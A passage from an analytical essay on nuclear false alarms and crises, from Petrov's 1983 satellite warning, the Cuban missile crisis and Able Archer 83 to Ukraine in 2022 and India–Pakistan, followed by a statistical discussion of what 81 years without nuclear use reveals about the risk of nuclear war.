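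The alert might also have alarmed the Soviet Union. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect the American precautions, take precautions of their own and set off a chain reaction. One official replied only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. In the model, each visible precaution raises the other leader's estimate of the likelihood of an attack before any alarm sounds, which makes the next false alarm dangerous.

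### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the shift at the bunker near Moscow that received the data. Within minutes he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later told David Hoffman of The Washington Post that he had relied partly on a gut feeling, and on his belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars showed no missiles, but they could detect them only at much closer range.

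The satellites were new, and they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that around the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight into the sensor. The sensor registered the glare as missile exhaust.

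Petrov's job was to assess the satellite data and report to commanders, who would then have had to persuade the Soviet leadership. He could not launch anything himself. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, argues that radars would have had to confirm a satellite alarm before any launch. He thinks that Soviet leaders would probably have waited until warheads exploded on their territory. Tertrais likewise treats Petrov as one of several barriers. Popular accounts, such as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), nonetheless often say that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war.

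Petrov was right to treat a report of only five missiles as weak evidence of an attack. In the model, suppose that only 1 per cent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and that the satellites produced a false report of this kind 1 per cent of the time. The report would then be equally likely with or without an attack, so it should not have changed his estimate of the chance of one. A less thoughtful officer might have trusted the computer, which rated the warning as highly reliable.

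It is harder to establish how much depended on Petrov, because the evidence is much thinner than for the American alarms. Historians have American memos and chronologies written within days or weeks, but for the Soviet alarm they rely mainly on what Petrov and a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, said in the 1990s and later. These accounts support the claims that the alarm happened and that Petrov judged it correctly, but they cannot show what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed it. Petrov also said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the incident, which is the kind of blame that Sagan thinks discourages honest reporting.

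This alarm came at a worse time than the other three. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and the war scare around the NATO exercise Able Archer followed in November. The World quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year. If Soviet leaders thought an attack was likely, they would have found a false alarm more believable than Carter's officials did in 1979. In that case, the main reason to think the alarm would not have led to a launch is Podvig's argument that Soviet leaders intended to wait for explosions before retaliating, even if a sensor failed and an officer believed it.

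The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, which would give leaders who trusted it less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leaders had been lost, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. This reduced the danger from false alarms, but it created another danger by leaving the final decision to those officers.

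### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar crew on the Kola Peninsula detected the rocket, which looked to them like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crew.

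The radar's warning went up the chain of command and, by most accounts, activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would use to authorize a nuclear launch. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used it for the first time. Russian officers worked out that the rocket was not heading for their country well before it came down near Svalbard, about 24 minutes after launch.

Inter Press Service lists the episode among the false warnings that risked catastrophe, and some popular accounts describe Yeltsin as minutes away from starting a nuclear war. Podvig sees much less danger in it. He thinks the warning system worked as it was supposed to, detecting an unexpected rocket, passing the information on and tracking its flight, and that nobody seriously considered a launch. Tertrais is similarly sceptical. Some Russian commentators at the time suspected that Yeltsin was exaggerating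 the incident to draw attention away from the war in Chechnya.

The sceptics have the stronger case. Russia's relations with the United States were good, there was only one rocket, and Russian satellites detected no launches from the American missile fields. Yeltsin would still have had to order a launch, and his officers would have had to relay the order and carry it out. However, the satellites were an imperfect check because they watched missile fields on land, and the crew was worried about a launch from a submarine. The public has only Yeltsin's remarks and later recollections, so nobody outside the Russian government can say with confidence what he and his generals discussed.

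The false alarm happened because a letter announcing a scientific launch did not get from one office to another. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share launch data, but it never opened. The centre would have given them another way to identify such a rocket.

Good judgement helped in all four cases, but the 1983 alarm required the most of it, because Petrov had to assess a new system before the radars could help him. In 1979 and 1980 the officers mostly had to compare two sources of data that plainly disagreed. In 1995 Russian officers could watch a single rocket until it turned out to be harmless. Better procedures can make such comparisons easier, and survivable forces can give leaders time to wait for them. But none of these protections controls when a chip fails or sunlight hits a cloud, and the two American alarms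 and the Norwegian rocket came by chance when neither government expected a war.

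## How much control leaders had in nuclear crises

Besides the danger of false alarms, a pilot or submarine captain may do something in a crisis that looks like the start of a war, even if neither side wants one. Leaders' restraint, their subordinates' actions and luck have all helped keep such incidents from becoming nuclear wars, but historians disagree about how much each contributed. For several crises, the evidence is so thin that a single new document could change their conclusions.

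### Two spy planes over Cuba and Siberia

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. By 27 October, the two men were exchanging letters about a settlement, but their forces came into dangerous contact three times that day.

In the morning, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile destroyed an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island had given the order after failing to reach their commander, Issa Pliyev. They had no authority from Moscow, and Khrushchev seems to have thought at first that the Cubans had fired it. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened. Several advisers now wanted to go ahead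 with the strike, but Kennedy decided to wait.

Meanwhile, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying another U-2 from Alaska to the North Pole to collect debris from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and he strayed over the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters to escort him home. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads, and according to Sagan, only the pilots' discipline kept them from firing the nuclear missiles. The Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to reach Maultsby, who glided back to Alaska almost out of fuel. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

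Kennedy's restraint mattered most over Cuba, where he set aside a plan to retaliate. His restraint could not help Maultsby, because Kennedy did not hear about the flight until it had gone wrong.

Khrushchev was restraining his own forces too. He forbade Pliyev to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission, and Moscow repeated the ban on 27 October. Kennedy did not know about the ban or the warheads it covered. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), the warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there. If Kennedy had ordered the invasion his generals favoured, the ban would have depended on Soviet officers obeying it while under attack. They might have done so. Beloborodov, the officer in charge of the warheads, thought "only madmen" could start a nuclear war.

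### Submarine B-59

Leaders had the least control at sea. Four Soviet submarines had left the Kola Peninsula on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), their captains had oral instructions to fire it if an American attack holed their submarine. The US Navy, unaware of the torpedoes, planned to drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said they never received it.

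On 27 October, American destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped their charges. John Peterson, an American officer who took part, acknowledged 40 years later that the explosions might have sounded very different to the men below. The crew had spent weeks in extreme heat in a boat not designed for the tropics. That night B-59 had to surface to charge its batteries. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

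Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. In the best-known version of the story, Savitsky orders his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo while charges explode around the submerged B-59, and Arkhipov talks him out of it. This version developed from the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio intercept unit.

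According to material that the National Security Archive published in 2022, the danger came after the boat had surfaced. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower, powerful searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

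Arkhipov did not claim to have saved anyone. He said only that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft was firing past the boat. He was responding to a journalist's story about the torpedo that he thought defamed Soviet officers, so he had a reason to play the incident down. But the men who said Savitsky called for the torpedo did not witness the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. The report the captains drafted for Moscow in December 1962 does not mention the incident.

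Savitsky therefore probably panicked, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him, but nobody can show that Savitsky would otherwise have fired. He might have come to his senses while the crew prepared the torpedo. The best reason to doubt this is Arkhipov's own remark that if Savitsky had dived at once, nobody underwater would have stopped to ask whether the aircraft had been shooting at the boat or around it. If he was right, the blocked stairway may have mattered as much as anything he said. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have intervened in those few minutes.

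Russia still keeps its files on the submarine operation secret. Because the instructions about the torpedoes were oral, historians have only the captains' memories of them. A written order requiring Moscow's permission to fire would make the incident look less dangerous. A record of Savitsky admitting he had meant to fire would greatly strengthen Blanton's claim.

### Kennedy's odds

Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear war much smaller, perhaps one in a hundred, because both leaders were prudent and had final control of their forces.

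The two estimates conflict even though Kennedy was talking about war and Bundy about nuclear war. If the chance of war was one in three, Bundy's figure implies that such a war had only a 3 per cent chance of becoming nuclear. That is hard to believe given the nuclear warheads in Cuba and the nuclear torpedoes at sea. Bundy was probably right that both leaders were looking for a way out, but he overrated their control. Khrushchev had not controlled the generals who shot down Anderson's plane. Kennedy's estimate was also only an impression. He did not know about the torpedoes, which should have raised his estimate, or about Khrushchev's ban, which should have lowered it.

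Kennedy's estimate creates another difficulty for the theory of rational restraint. A leader who values his cities at 1,000 should accept a one in three chance of losing them only for a gain worth more than 333. Stigler (2016) argues in *The Danger of False Peril* that Kennedy exaggerated the threat from the missiles. The Soviet Union had 3,322 nuclear warheads at the time of the crisis and about 45,000 in 1986, and the United States lived with them, so it could probably have tolerated a few in Cuba. If so, Kennedy ran a very large risk for a small gain, which does not look like Waltz's "aversion to running catastrophic risks".

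Kennedy's defenders can reply that giving way was dangerous too, since Khrushchev might have pressed harder over Berlin, and that a war would not necessarily have destroyed every American city. Both points lower the estimate of how much risk Kennedy added by confronting Khrushchev. But he would still have accepted far more danger than Waltz expected of a leader facing a nuclear-armed rival.

### Able Archer 83

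In November 1983, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and then with an all-out attack. According to *Able Archer* (Fraise, 2023), some analysts believe the superpowers came close to war because the Soviets feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, while revisionists think this danger has been seriously overstated.

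The story first came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November suggesting that Moscow thought the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. He also described RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called that judgement overconfident, after its staff had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarizes the Board's findings. Soviet helicopters had moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and from 4 to 10 November 1983 Warsaw Pact air forces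 had stopped all flights except intelligence missions. The Board thought that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack.

Simon Miles searched the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and reached the opposite conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He writes that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers wanted a computer to weigh signs of an attack, such as full car parks at the White House and the slaughter of livestock, but they did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about the project had not yet been made.

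Soviet allies also knew the exercise well. East German officers described much of its script in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Their best spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, discussed only domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member, said that Able Archer had never come to the Politburo's attention.

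Jones and Miles disagree about how ordinary the exercise was. The National Security Archive (2013) identifies at least four features that earlier exercises lacked. Jones and colleagues mention new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers during the wider manoeuvres that autumn. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Miles answers that NATO held such exercises every year and that Soviet officers listened for the signals that would accompany a real order to use nuclear weapons.

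The best evidence for a scare is the Soviet alert, which does not rely on Gordievsky's account. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, described it in a memorandum quoted in the National Security Archive's *Editorial Note*. On 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order covered the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming device because its load unbalanced the aircraft. American analysts inferred from this that its crews were loading weapons they had never carried before.

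The purpose of the alert is less clear. Governments may ready their forces to attack, to send a message, or to protect themselves from attack, as the Carnegie Endowment notes about a Soviet alert against China in 1969. Miles argues that the 1983 alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear strikes. Commanders who expected a disguised attack were unlikely to relax then. He adds that missile officers were told to be more watchful because of a Soviet holiday on 7 November.

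Even the dates of the exercise are disputed. In a letter in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), Nate Jones uses an Air Force report to reject the dates of 2 to 11 November given by another historian, Gordon Barrass. Perroots thought the exercise began on 3 November, and Miles dates its nuclear scenario to 7 to 11 November. If either Perroots or Miles is right, the alert began before the exercise, so it may have been a precaution planned in advance rather than a panic caused by something Soviet officers saw.

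Miles has the better case about the Soviet leadership. His sources from several countries agree, but they have gaps. The KGB's archives remain closed, retired officials had little reason to admit to a panic, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was ill and made what policy he could from his sickbed. The Board's evidence is stronger about the air force, where some units clearly did arm for war. State Department historians still consider it unclear whether those units actually feared an attack.

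On the American side, much depended on Perroots, whose commander asked him whether to raise the readiness of American aircraft in response. He advised waiting. His caution helped, but so did his ignorance of the intelligence that made the alert look most serious. A report that Soviet aircraft in Poland had prepared "for immediate use of nuclear weapons" reached him only in December, and he later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known. The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". According to Gordievsky, Soviet analysts expected a real attack to start from the stage of alert that NATO was simulating that day, so an actual American alert could have seemed to confirm their fears.

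If Soviet leaders were never afraid, the episode is little evidence of whether fear of retaliation restrains leaders. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's findings but doubts that such a familiar exercise was a good test of nuclear stability. He thinks Petrov's alarm that September may be more informative. The most useful missing document would be the order that started the Soviet air alert, especially if it includes a reason. In 2015, Britain was also still withholding its report on the Soviet preparations.

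### Ukraine in autumn 2022

Seven months after invading Ukraine, Russia was losing ground, and some 30,000 of its troops were in danger of being trapped at Kherson, on the west bank of the Dnipro river. American intelligence agencies learned that Russian commanders were discussing the use of nuclear weapons. The agencies reportedly estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use one under certain conditions. The journalist Bob Woodward wrote that the condition was the encirclement of the troops at Kherson, while David Sanger of The New York Times described a wider collapse that threatened Russia's hold on Crimea.

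People who repeat the figure often leave out the condition. If the agencies saw a one in five chance of such a collapse, and almost no chance of nuclear use without one, their overall estimate would have been about 10 per cent. In November the Russian army withdrew across the river in good order, so nobody found out what President Vladimir Putin would have done if it had been trapped.

Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. In a January 2026 assessment, the Carnegie Endowment judged that most were frightening references to Russia's arsenal, or gestures that Russia did not back up by changing the status of its nuclear forces. Carnegie made an exception for late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were "setting the stage for possibly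 detonating" smaller nuclear weapons to stop the Ukrainian advance.

Putin accepted a humiliating retreat instead of using a nuclear weapon, as the theory of rational restraint predicts, but he may never have seriously considered using one. American officials said at the time they had seen no sign of Russia moving nuclear weapons, and Putin reportedly took no part in the commanders' conversations. His generals may have been drawing up options nobody had asked for, as military staffs often do.

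The outcome depended partly on luck, because a faster Ukrainian advance could have cut off the Russian retreat and created the condition that worried Washington. Ukraine's commanders had good reason to advance quickly, and they could not know exactly when doing so would become dangerous.

A record of Putin asking his generals to prepare a strike would make the scare look far more serious than an intercepted conversation between officers does. If the full transcripts showed only routine planning, the 50 per cent estimate would look too high. Until either emerges, Carnegie's judgement that this period was different from the rest is reasonable, though outsiders cannot check the secret evidence behind it.

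### India and Pakistan

During the 1999 Kargil conflict in Kashmir, Pakistan may have put nuclear forces on alert without its prime minister's knowledge. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Bill Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear missiles. When Clinton raised this with Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif on 4 July, Sharif seemed surprised. Pervez Musharraf, then head of Pakistan's army, called the idea preposterous and wrote that Pakistan could not yet deliver a nuclear weapon.

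The two prime ministers showed more restraint than the officers who had planned Pakistan's incursion. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, forbade his air force to cross the line dividing Kashmir, although this made the fighting harder for Indian troops. Sharif agreed to withdraw, and he has since said that the army misled him about the plan. If Riedel is right, Sharif came close to losing control of his nuclear forces as well as his army, but by Musharraf's account there was no nuclear alert. No public documents support Riedel's account, so releasing the American intelligence would do the most to settle the matter.

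On 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India made no public statement for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Five months later, it dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

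The missile landed before India's leaders had any chance to show restraint. Pakistan's leaders showed restraint by responding with protests and demands for a joint inquiry. This was easier because there was only one missile, it did little damage, and the two countries were not in a crisis. The full report of India's inquiry would show how many safeguards the crew had bypassed, and so how easily another crew could do the same.

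A stray missile would have been much harder to recognize in May 2025, when India and Pakistan were firing missiles and drones at each other's territory. India had blamed Pakistan for an attack in April in which gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. After the ceasefire on 10 May, President Donald Trump said, "We stopped a nuclear conflict." But according to the Carnegie Endowment, new papers by Pakistani and Indian analysts found that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought that the other had made one.

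The analysts' finding is stronger evidence than Trump's statement because Trump wanted credit for the ceasefire. Carnegie notes that leaders sometimes seek political support by relieving people's fear of nuclear war. India also denies that American mediation ended the fighting.

However, a war can become nuclear without a threat. One Indian strike hit Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters of the organization that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officers could have mistaken it for the start of an attack on their arsenal. On the same day, Pakistani officials told reporters that the country's nuclear command body would meet, and the defence minister then denied it. Both governments showed restraint in choosing their targets and stopping after four days, but each depended on the other's officers interpreting its choices correctly. If Pakistan's orders to its nuclear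 units that night show no change in readiness, Trump was almost certainly exaggerating the danger. If they include an order to move warheads, the danger was serious even though nobody had made a threat.

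## What the years without nuclear war show

None of these false alarms and crises ended in nuclear use, and by August 2026 the world had gone 81 years without it. Many people in 1945 feared that nuclear war would soon follow unless governments banned the weapons or put them under international control (Avey, 2023). The main explanations for the absence of nuclear use are leaders' fear of retaliation, luck and a moral taboo. All three are consistent with such a long period, so its length alone is not enough to choose between them.

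### Two reviews of the same incidents

The best-known argument that luck helped prevent nuclear war is *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014). They used declassified documents, testimony and interviews to examine what had brought nuclear use closer, and what had prevented it, in 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. They concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times "saved the day", often by disregarding protocol. Their examples include Petrov and Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer who in November 1962 correctly judged that a spy's telephoned warning was a fraud.

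Tertrais came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He reviewed 37 episodes, both alleged crises and technical incidents, and found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful, with rare exceptions. In his view, none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war, and some were very far from it.

Some of this disagreement comes from how each review chose its cases. Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which misperception created danger and human judgement ended it. They left out the 1961 Berlin crisis because the evidence suggested that both sides had escalated deliberately, and they left out accidents with the weapons themselves. This selection made them likely to find that individual judgement mattered. They also wrote that the probability of nuclear use had certainly been higher than expected, which is hard to defend because they accepted that nobody can ever quantify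 how close any incident came.

A longer list like Tertrais's has a different weakness. Adding incidents that were unlikely to lead to war makes the typical incident look safe, but the typical incident may contribute little of the total danger. Suppose 36 incidents each had a one in a thousand chance of causing a nuclear war and one had a one in three chance, the low end of Kennedy's estimate for war over Cuba. That incident would have carried about nine times as much danger as the other 36 combined.

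The reviewers mostly accept the same facts about Petrov but disagree about whether his decision was luck. Tertrais counts a careful officer as part of a system that worked. Lewis and colleagues distinguish the prudence they admire from trained judgement, because prudence may include disobeying orders. An air force that trains officers to follow a procedure can hardly rely on them to break it at the right moment. One way to settle the disagreement would be to ask how many of the other officers who might have been on duty would have made the same decision. If nearly all of them would have, the Soviet Union had a good safeguard, but if only half would have, it was lucky that Petrov was on duty. Nobody ran that test, but the American officers of 1979 and 1980 would probably do better on it because they could check the sensors directly.

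Benoît Pelopidas, one of the four Chatham House researchers, has since developed the point about luck in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), where he argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. He uses French records of the Cuban missile crisis to dispute the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If he is right, each crisis that ends well may make the next one more dangerous, because leaders who think their predecessors had the crisis under control have less reason to be afraid.

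However, *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos's study of the 1983 war scare, suggests that experiences of nuclear luck can make leaders more careful. These findings are compatible, because a leader can learn caution only from a narrow escape he knows about, and governments kept many of the incidents secret for years. Lewis and colleagues also point out that people tend to forget near-misses.

### What 81 quiet years allow

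If the yearly risk of nuclear war is a constant p, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)⁸¹. The table gives the risk over the next century for four values of p.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | about 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The last row gives the usual statistical upper limit on the yearly risk, about 3.6 per cent. If the risk had been higher, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would have been less than one in twenty. This counts against the gloomiest predictions. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow warned that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. Even at a yearly risk of 10 per cent, which is lower than he implied, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be about one in 5,000.

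Below that limit, the years without nuclear war are weak evidence of how high the risk is. They are only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. Yet nuclear war in the next century would be unlikely at the lower risk and more likely than not at the higher one. Showing from the record alone that the yearly risk was no higher than 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without nuclear war.

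Official standards have sometimes been far stricter than that. Lewis and colleagues describe a 1955 US Army study that put the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in the United States at one in 100,000 a year. If governments held nuclear war to the same standard, it would take about 300,000 years without one to show that they had met it. So defenders of deterrence cannot rely on the length of the peace alone, and need independent reasons to think the risk is low.

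The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the actual risk has varied a great deal. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes each nuclear state as having an inclination to use its weapons and a threshold that this inclination must cross. War and severe crises raise the inclination, while leaders' attitudes, international norms and the availability of other weapons affect the threshold. On most days the two are far apart, so the average risk over 81 years mixes thousands of safe days with a few very dangerous ones. A calm decade is therefore poor evidence of how the next crisis would end.

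If the risk shrinks over time, nuclear war need not be inevitable. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fiftieth of its value each year. The chance that nuclear war ever happens is then about 39 per cent. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, that chance would approach certainty over time. Baum and colleagues mention a 1989 theoretical model by Avenhaus and others that assumes this general kind of decline. Whether the risk is in fact declining is a political question, and the loss of arms control treaties and the growth of China's arsenal are reasons to doubt that it is.

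Even the starting date affects the result. The count begins just after the only nuclear war so far. Baum and colleagues include that war in their data, and one war in 82 years would be a frequency of about 1.2 per cent a year. But Japan had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally in 1945. Its bombing is evidence of what a nuclear state may do when it need not fear retaliation, so it does not count against a theory that depends on that fear.

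### Counting near-misses

No two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war, so some researchers count near-misses instead. They split the yearly risk into the number of near-misses a year and the chance that a given near-miss escalates to nuclear use.

The Chatham House list has 13 incidents in 40 years, or about one every three years. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of escalating, the yearly risk would be about 0.03 per cent. It would be about 0.3 per cent if the chance were 1 per cent, and about 3 per cent if it were 10 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the chance of escalation, which nobody has measured.

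The good outcomes are a little evidence that the risk of escalation was low. If each incident had a 1 per cent chance of escalating, all 13 would end safely 88 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent of the time if the chance were 10 per cent. The outcomes therefore favour 1 per cent over 10 per cent by about 3.5 to 1, which would not change the mind of someone who began with a strong opinion either way. They are much stronger evidence against a 50 per cent chance, because all 13 incidents would then end safely only about once in 8,000 tries.

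Four of the 13 incidents occurred in October and November 1962, so they were not separate tests. Counting those four as one leaves ten incidents, and the evidence for 1 per cent over 10 per cent falls to about 2.6 to 1. Clustering also adds to the danger, since a false alarm is easier to believe during another emergency.

Other researchers have drawn up very different lists. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, also counts 13 well-documented close calls of accidental or unauthorized use, but the match is a coincidence. His definition covers, for example, sending ships or aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons into a crisis zone. He adds 12 occasions on which leaders considered using the weapons deliberately, such as the Berlin crisis of 1948 and the siege of Khe Sanh in Vietnam in 1968. Lewis and colleagues concentrated on misjudgement, so a risk calculated from their list leaves out most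 of the danger of deliberate use.

Any public list of close calls is also incomplete. Bennett expects the real number to be higher, since the people involved have strong reasons to hide them and some may never have realized what they nearly caused. The available information also varies by country. Lewis and colleagues know of no reported incident in China and have very little information about North Korea, and they warn against penalizing Britain and the United States for being more open.

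Undiscovered near-misses would have two opposite effects on estimates of the danger. Suppose there had been 130 near-misses instead of 13. They would have happened ten times as often, but all 130 would also have ended safely. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of escalation, the chance of all 130 ending safely would have been about one in a million, so the real chance of escalation per incident would almost certainly be lower. When a government declassifies another incident, it therefore supports both the critics' claim that things go wrong more often than people knew and Tertrais's reply that the safeguards have held more often too.

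A long list of incidents can also mislead if readers treat every incident as equally dangerous. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, perhaps the largest set available. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 1 in 550. But the incidents range from the Cuban missile crisis to a false missile alert in Hawaii, and surviving dozens of mild ones is little evidence of how dangerous the worst one was.

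### Models and forecasts

Estimates from formal models have the same problems. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that opinions about how often deterrence would fail differ so widely that even an estimate correct to within a factor of ten might improve the debate. For an earlier estimate, published in 2008, he counted three events in 50 years that might have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba, and one that did, which gives a 2 per cent chance of such a crisis each year. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to nuclear use at between 10 and 50 per cent, and the chance that nuclear use would grow into full-scale war in the same range. Multiplying the three numbers gives a yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The count of crises comes from history, but the other two numbers are Hellman's own judgement,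 and they account for the whole width of the range.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a more elaborate model to estimate a narrower risk, that of a nuclear war that begins because American or Russian leaders believe a false alarm. The model is a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It assumes that false alarms arrive at random but at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). The median estimate of the annual probability of such a war was 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent.

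The top of that range is 350 times the bottom. The risk is hard to estimate mainly because no leader has launched after a convincing false alarm, so no one knows how likely a leader would be to do so. However, the years without such a war count against the highest figures. Both countries have had missiles and warning systems for about 60 years, and at a yearly risk of 7 per cent they would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of avoiding such a war for that long.

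Two of these researchers, Baum and Barrett, became more cautious when they widened the model to every kind of nuclear war. They and de Neufville identified 14 scenarios, including deliberate attacks, escalation from conventional war and retaliation for an attack that never happened. They declined to put a probability on any of them, because an estimate would take considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. Their literature review found only a handful of earlier attempts to estimate such probabilities in seven decades.

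They still think the probabilities are worth estimating, because governments already make choices that depend on them. Keeping missiles on high alert is meant to deter an attack, but it makes an accidental launch more likely. A government that keeps them on alert is assuming that the deterrence outweighs the added risk of an accident, whether or not anyone has tried to check.

Another method is to ask people for forecasts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was about 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters, or roughly 0.2 and 0.05 per cent a year.

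Specialists in nuclear danger may overestimate it because they think about it so much. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, and no one knows yet whether their skill extends to events that may not happen for decades. The forecasts also leave out smaller nuclear attacks, so they are not directly comparable with the models.

The Carnegie Endowment's newer study, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), focuses less on the total risk and uses forecasting to find where people disagree. They disagreed most about which paths to escalation are most likely and how far the initial crisis shapes what follows. They disagreed somewhat less about whether leaders could control events after the first use of a nuclear weapon. The researchers concluded that governments had neglected two promising measures: making it less likely that nuclear forces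 go on alert, and easing the pressure to escalate after a weapon has gone off. Governments could act on both without agreeing on a yearly probability of nuclear war.

Taken at face value, the central estimates range from about 0.05 to 0.9 per cent a year, which would give a cumulative risk of about 5 to 60 per cent over a century. All of them are compatible with 81 years without nuclear war, but they are not independent, because modellers and forecasters have studied the same few crises. Even so, if the annual risk were as low as the Army's one in 100,000, nearly everyone who has tried to estimate it would have overestimated it by a factor of 50 or more.

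### Whether survivors can trust the record

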